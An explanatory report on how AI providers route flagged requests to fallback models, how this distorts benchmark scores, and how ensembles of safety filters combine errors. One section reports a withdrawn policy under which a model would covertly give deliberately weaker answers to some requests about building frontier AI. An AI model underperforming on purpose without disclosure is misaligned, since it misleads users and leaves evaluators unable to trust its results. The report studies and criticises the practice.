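4. For about an hour, the API usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model.

Developers can also write the retry code themselves or use Anthropic's software. A classifier may stop a response after the model has started writing, and if no fallback is set up, the developer should discard the unfinished text. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal. A bank that monitored only error codes would miss these refusals, because each one counts as a successful response.

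### How often the classifiers act

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The rate depends heavily on the type of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, switched to Opus 4.8 partway through.

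Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. In August 2026, it narrowed the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the rules defining dangerous and harmless requests, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now interpret laboratory results and answer everyday health questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks.

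The 85% figure measures the drop in how often the classifier acts, not how many dangerous requests it misses. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no miss rate. If the old classifier stopped 1,000 biology requests, the new one would stop about 150 of them. An outsider would need to know how many of the other 850 were dangerous to judge the change.

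Anthropic's billing rules provide some indirect evidence about false positives. Anthropic charges for requests refused before any output when the refusal concerns biology, frontier AI development or reasoning extraction, where it says false positives are low. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, which suggests that its cybersecurity classifier blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic also warns Fable users to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity tasks, so a bank's security team might get many of its answers from Opus 4.8, even though the average user rarely does.

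### The dispute over hidden limits

Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology fallbacks were visible from the start. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026, *Fortune*) reported that the dispute concerned a different safeguard. The model's 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would give weaker answers to some requests about building frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fable still handled these requests itself instead of passing them to another model.

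Researchers objected that a user could receive a deliberately poor answer and mistake it for the model's best effort. Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so a robust one takes longer to build, while it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner with few false positives. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API users would receive a reason for the refusal.

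Anthropic's original policy would also have caused problems for evaluators. They could not have told from the results which answers had been deliberately weakened and which were failures of ability, so they would not have known which to exclude. Visible fallbacks leave a record that evaluators can count.

### Why the second model need not have a better safety score

ChatGPT and Claude both send sensitive topics to a model chosen for its training or its lower capability, not for scoring a few points better in a benchmark category. OpenAI first sent these topics to reasoning models because of how those models were trained. It switched to Instant once it judged that Instant handled distress as well as the reasoning model. OpenAI did consider performance in making that switch, but the repaired weakness was far larger than a few points.

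Anthropic bases its choices more directly on capability. It considers Opus 5 less able than Fable 5 to do the long research tasks that could lead to a biological weapon, so Opus 5 can answer biology questions that Fable 5 passes to it. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5 and has classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

A less capable model can be the safer choice even if it complies with dangerous requests more often, because its help may be less useful to an attacker. Suppose Fable would fail on 2% of dangerous requests on some topic and Opus on 5%, but each Fable failure would do ten times as much harm. If an Opus failure counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm per 100 requests is 5 units for Opus and 20 for Fable. A router based on failure rates would still choose Fable, and HarmBench's scores would not measure this difference in severity.

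A topic rule is also easier to apply than learned routing, because the classifier only has to recognise a biology request, while a learned router has to predict which of two models will fail on it. Such predictions were much less accurate for categories held out of the router's training. A classifier can still miss a dangerous request that looks like ordinary research. The two systems are therefore evidence that companies find routing by topic useful, but not that a bank should build a routing table from small differences in a category profile.

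### Scores that belong to two models

When Fable 5 passes part of a test to Opus, the published score measures the two models' combined performance. R&D World (2026) compiled results from Anthropic's system card for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of ability.

| Model | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with fallback to Opus 4.8 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

If Fable scored 88.0%, like Mythos, on the 79.1% of attempts without a fallback, counting every fallback as a failure would reduce its overall score to about 70%, well below Opus 4.8. Fable's published lead over Opus therefore depends on letting Opus finish some of the work.

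On the same assumption, the attempts that switched to Opus averaged about 70%, lower than Opus's 82.7% on the whole test. The tasks that trigger the classifiers may be harder than the others, or Opus may do worse when it takes over partway through. The totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Independent testers stated explicitly that their results combined a model with a fallback. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked "Claude Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8" four points ahead of Opus 4.8 alone. In *Claude Fable 5*, Vals AI also used Opus as the fallback because Fable often refused biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI's Terminal-Bench score was 80.5%, almost 4 points below Anthropic's, so other parts of the test setup may also affect the results.

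On a safety benchmark, turning off fallback has the opposite effect, because a refusal of a harmful request counts as a success. A system's failure rate in a category is

system's failure rate = (1 − q) × first model's rate on requests that pass + q × fallback model's rate on flagged requests

where q is the share of requests that the classifier flags. Suppose it flags 90% of a benchmark's cybersecurity prompts, Fable fails on 1% of the rest, and Opus fails on 10% of the flagged prompts. The system's failure rate is then 9.1%, and nearly all the failures are Opus's. Without fallback, flagged prompts end in refusals and the rate is 0.1%. Both results could appear under the name "Claude Fable 5", although neither measures the model without its classifiers. FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, in tests that included biological and cyber threats, probably also reflects the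 classifiers as well as the model.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, lets an evaluator choose what happens when a model refuses a request. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes the `fallback_models` setting, which passes refused requests to the models listed. By default, Inspect leaves the refusal in place and usually scores it as zero, the same as a failed task. A second setting, `fail_on_refusal`, reports an error instead, so the evaluator can tell refusals from failed tasks.

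The evaluation framework Inspect records which model produced each response, including later messages that go straight to the fallback model without a new refusal, so an evaluator can report how much of a test each model answered. The tested combination of models may still differ from the one users get. For example, UK AISI lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5 in Inspect, but Anthropic's apps send Fable's biology requests to Opus 5.

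Anyone reporting a category score for such a system should therefore name the fallback model and the test date. After the August 2026 update, Fable 5 answered many biology questions that Opus had previously handled, so its biology score could have changed even if Anthropic had changed neither model.

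## Combining several models' answers or verdicts

With routing and fallback, each answer normally comes from one model. An ensemble combines several models' outputs, so the other models can correct one model's mistake. This helps less the more often the models make the same mistake.

### Votes, panels and vetoes

In a vote, each model answers the request separately and the system returns the most common answer. Voting suits multiple-choice questions and yes-or-no decisions. Two models rarely write identical free text, so a chatbot would first have to reduce each reply to something it can count, such as whether the reply is a refusal.

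In a panel, one model writes the answer and several others judge it. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of risks to national security and public safety, uses a panel of language models to score responses against criteria specific to each prompt. A deployer could use a panel to stop harmful answers before users see them, but the panel would not supply better ones.

A veto blocks a request or an answer if any model flags it. Bhatti and Vaddina applied this rule to HELM Safety's two judges, counting a response as a failure if either judge flagged it. The judges disagreed on about a sixth of the responses, so requiring both to object would have halved the models' average failure rate, from roughly 34% to 17%.

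A veto can also apply across the messages of a conversation. *RealHarm* (2025) tested ten moderation systems on records of real failures, and counted an unsafe conversation as detected if a system flagged any message in it. A live filter with this rule needs a very low false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, it would block 18% of harmless 20-message conversations.

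### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose three models each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. The second figure is realistic for a recent filter: *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 4% on XSTest's harmless prompts. If the models miss requests independently, the chance that at least two of them miss the same one is

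majority's miss rate = 3m²(1 − m) + m³

where m is each model's miss rate. For m = 10%, the result is 2.8%.

Now suppose that half of each model's misses are on requests that all three miss. These requests make up 5% of the harmful ones, and a majority vote misses all of them. On the other 95%, each model independently misses about 5.3%, so a majority vote misses 0.8%. The vote's overall miss rate is 5% + 0.95 × 0.8%, or 5.8%. The table applies the same assumptions to the other rules and to false alarms.

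| Rule for blocking | Harmful requests missed, independent errors | Harmful requests missed, half of errors shared | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| At least two of three object | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Any of three objects | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 9.8% |
| All three object | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.01% | 2.5% |

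When the models' errors are independent, the veto almost eliminates missed harmful requests but raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 14%. When the models share half their errors, the veto misses nearly as many harmful requests as the majority vote does and still produces more than three times as many false alarms.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which compares 14 models built to detect harmful content, treats the share of harmful content caught as the critical measure, because a miss is more dangerous than a false alarm. This is an argument for the veto, but harmful content is usually rare, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many people. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human reviewers judged only 2.7% of a random sample of posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe.

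At that rate, 27 of every 1,000 posts are harmful. If half of errors are shared, the majority would block about 25.4 of them along with 26 harmless posts, and the veto would block about 25.6 along with 95 harmless posts. In every 5,000 posts, the veto would catch one more harmful post than the majority and block about 340 more harmless ones. A platform might accept that for credible threats of violence but probably not for profanity, so it could reserve the veto for the most severe categories.

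### How often models make the same mistake

Most measurements of shared errors come from tests of ability. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
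|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options and the HELM questions had four. On both leaderboards, pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often, while having the same developer added only 2 points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points and having the same developer added 7.

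Using models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Some of the agreement between accurate models may come from errors in the answer key, since both models could give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

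The same problem affects panels of judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was stronger for models from the same provider. Adding more judges would not correct these grades if the judges had the same misconceptions.

Deployers can't use these percentages directly to calculate how often combined safety filters fail. A verdict of harmful or safe can be wrong in only one way, so two models that are both wrong always agree. Deployers need to know how often both are wrong, which Kim and colleagues deliberately left out of their measure.

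In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and measured how much shared errors reduced the accuracy of a vote among models.

| Method | Share of questions correct |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model correct | 98.4% |

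If the models had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right more than 98% of the time. Independent mistakes would also have left only about three questions that all 15 models answered correctly, but there were 95. Some questions were easy for every model, while many models failed on others. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

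The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a good choice for a buyer who had no idea which model was best. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is therefore too strong. The vote lost to the best model partly because every model had an equal vote, including two that were right on less than 60% of the questions. A vote among the top four might have done better, although those models tended to choose the same answers. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

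Ensembles should work better when errors can cancel out. One model's numerical estimate may be too high and another's too low, so their average can be more accurate than either. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 15 open models, most of them small, on questions that require rough estimates of quantities. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had been unbiased on each question.

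The design effect explains this, and it also reduces the value of prompts from one template. Errors in answers from the same model had a correlation ρ of 0.906, so thirty answers were worth 1.1 independent ones. Across different models, ρ was 0.591, and thirty answers were worth 1.65 independent ones. Even answers from an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be worth only 1.7.

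Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried 4,928 mixtures of models, and none was significantly better than a team made up only of the best model. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of the models' answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. Agreement after a debate is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Choosing models that add information

If the most accurate models make similar mistakes, an ensemble may do better with a slightly weaker model that makes different ones. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, select models from their past answers to true-or-false questions:

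1. Start with the model whose answers carry the most information about the truth, usually the most accurate one.
2. For each remaining model, estimate how much its answer would reduce the uncertainty that the chosen models' answers leave.
3. Add the model with the largest reduction, and repeat until the ensemble reaches its planned size.

The ensemble then answers from a lookup table. For each pattern of answers, such as true, true and false, the table gives the verdict that was most often right in the past.

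People sometimes describe such methods as choosing the models whose errors overlap least, but this one is subtler. If a model is as likely to be wrong about true statements as about false ones, its contribution is

gain = information about the right answer − overlap with the chosen models' answers + dependence between their errors

with each term in bits. An exact copy of a model that is right 90% of the time contributes 0.531 − 1 + 0.469 = 0, so it adds nothing. A model that is right only 80% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the first model's, contributes 0.278 − 0.173 + 0 = 0.105.

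The last term matters because good models agree mostly when they are right. Without it, the copy would score −0.469, lower than the 0 scored by a model that answers at random. A rule that only rewards accuracy and penalises overlapping answers can therefore select weak models simply because they disagree. On medical questions, such a rule selected Llama 3.1 8B, which was right 66% of the time, as the second model, and the combined models' error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

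The next table shows the full method's results. Each single model's error rate comes from one run, and the other error rates are averages over several runs.

| Test of ability | Best single model | Most accurate models together | Models chosen for new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medicine), five models | 16.9% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| MMLU (academic subjects), six models | 15.0% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

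Adding the next most accurate models made almost no difference, and adding models chosen for the new information they provided gained less than a percentage point. Many buyers would not pay for five or six models for so small a gain. Larger ensembles did worse. With all 13 models on MMLU, the error rate rose to 17.1%, partly because 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns of answers and the lookup table was built from only 8,000 past examples.

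Turkmen and colleagues also proved that more models can't remove the errors they share. If every model has the same error rate m and every pair has the same correlation ρ in a standard statistical model of their errors, then an unlimited number of models still has an error rate of

floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average correlation on the medical questions was 0.55. At that level, models that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together still miss 4.2%. At 0.90, the average in a test of classifying film reviews, they would miss 8.8%.

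### Shared failures on harmful requests

Models also tend to fail on the same harmful requests. In Bhatti and Vaddina's HELM results, the other models' failures on a prompt predicted whether a given model would fail (AUROC 0.80) better than the prompt's text did in unfamiliar categories.

The oracle's failure rates, in the middle column below, give a rough idea of how large the overlap is. The last column is calculated from the models' average failure rate of about 34%.

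| Models in a random pool | Prompts on which all fail | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.7% | about 12% |
| 5 | 2.9% | about 0.5% |

With five models, shared failures were about six times as common as they would be if the models failed independently. Some of this overlap comes from copyright requests and other prompts that were difficult for most of the 44 models, nearly all of which are now old.

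*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of closed models. A single dimension of safety accounted for most of the differences in how models refused different types of harm. A statistical model that combined each configuration's overall safety with the difficulty of the prompt and language predicted outcomes with an AUROC of 0.94. That figure also reflects differences between models and languages, so it isn't comparable with Bhatti and Vaddina's 0.80.

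Despite the overlap, an ensemble could reduce failures on harmful requests much more than voting improved the legal answers. A refusal is always a safe response to a harmful request, so an ensemble that refuses whenever any model refuses can match the oracle. Matching the oracle on legal questions would require determining which of the 15 models is right, and the system has no way to do that.

For random pools of five HELM models, an ensemble that refuses whenever any of its models refuses would gain the 7.7 points between the best fixed model and the oracle. That is more than twice the largest gain of Bhatti and Vaddina's router on familiar categories, and it requires no prediction of which model will fail. But the ensemble would also refuse more harmless requests. If each of the five models independently refused 5% of them, the ensemble would refuse 23%.

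The charity can't tell from a category profile how much it would gain by adding the invented model A to B. If the two models fail on self-harm requests independently, both fail on 0.6% of them, compared with 5% for B alone. If A fails on every request that B does, adding A changes only the cost and the number of refusals.

The charity would need both models' results on each prompt. Stanford AIMS publishes per-prompt results for the benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues built. However, good models fail so rarely that even 400 prompts give little evidence of how much their failures overlap. The safest of Bhatti and Vaddina's 44 models failed on 13 of 400 prompts (3.3%). In a category of 50 self-harm prompts, B would fail on two or three, and the estimate of its overlap with A would depend on those few. The charity would need about 600 self-harm prompts to see 30 of B's failures.

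### False alarms, delay and cost

When any one of several checks can block a task, the combination raises at least as many false alarms as the check that raises the most. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested filters for agents that act in physical surroundings, such as household robots. Llama Guard, Meta's filter model, wrongly stopped 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked at the perception stage and 18.39% at the planning stage. If either check could stop a task, together they would wrongly stop between 18.4% and 21.1% of safe tasks.

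False alarms also accounted for most of the loss of usefulness. The agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a filter and 59.2% with Llama Guard at the perception stage, but only 45.2% with EMBGuard, another filter, which had a false-alarm rate of 26.8% at the planning stage. Delays varied even more. Safe tasks took about 20 times as long as usual with RoboSafe, the slowest filter, but slightly less time than usual with Llama Guard at the planning stage, perhaps because it ended some tasks early.

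Checking a request with three models at once costs about three times as much as using one of them, and the slowest model determines the delay. Running the checks one after another can save money. A majority rule needs the third model only when the first two disagree. With the independent error rates used earlier and 2.7% of requests harmful, it would average 2.1 checks per request. A veto would average 2.8, because nearly all requests are harmless and every model has to pass a request before it is approved. Combining full answers costs even more, since each model has to write one.

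Combining verdicts works best when the models apply the same definition of harm. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems for detecting hate speech, most of them now old, and found that the outcome depended heavily on which system a platform used. If two systems disagree because only one counts insults as hate speech, a vote will apply whichever definition more of the models use rather than cancel out an error, and a veto will apply the strictest definition. The deployer should therefore settle the definition before combining verdicts.

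A deployer can also run extra checks only on doubtful verdicts. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a second model to estimate the probability that a filter's verdict is right, and the system accepts a verdict only if that probability is above a chosen threshold. With the filter Qwen3Guard, the system could accept about 36% of verdicts if the deployer tolerated errors in 10% of them. Another model or a person would need to check the other 64%, so in this case the method would reduce the number of extra checks only modestly.

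The deployer has to test the whole ensemble, whatever rule combines the answers or verdicts, because the members' separate scores don't show how their errors combine. The design of Scale AI's benchmark suits this test because it pairs each of its more than 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless one and reports both a risk score and an over-refusal score. The deployer could run the ensemble and its best member on such pairs, recording the cost and delay of each, to see which errors the additional models prevented and how much expense and delay they added.
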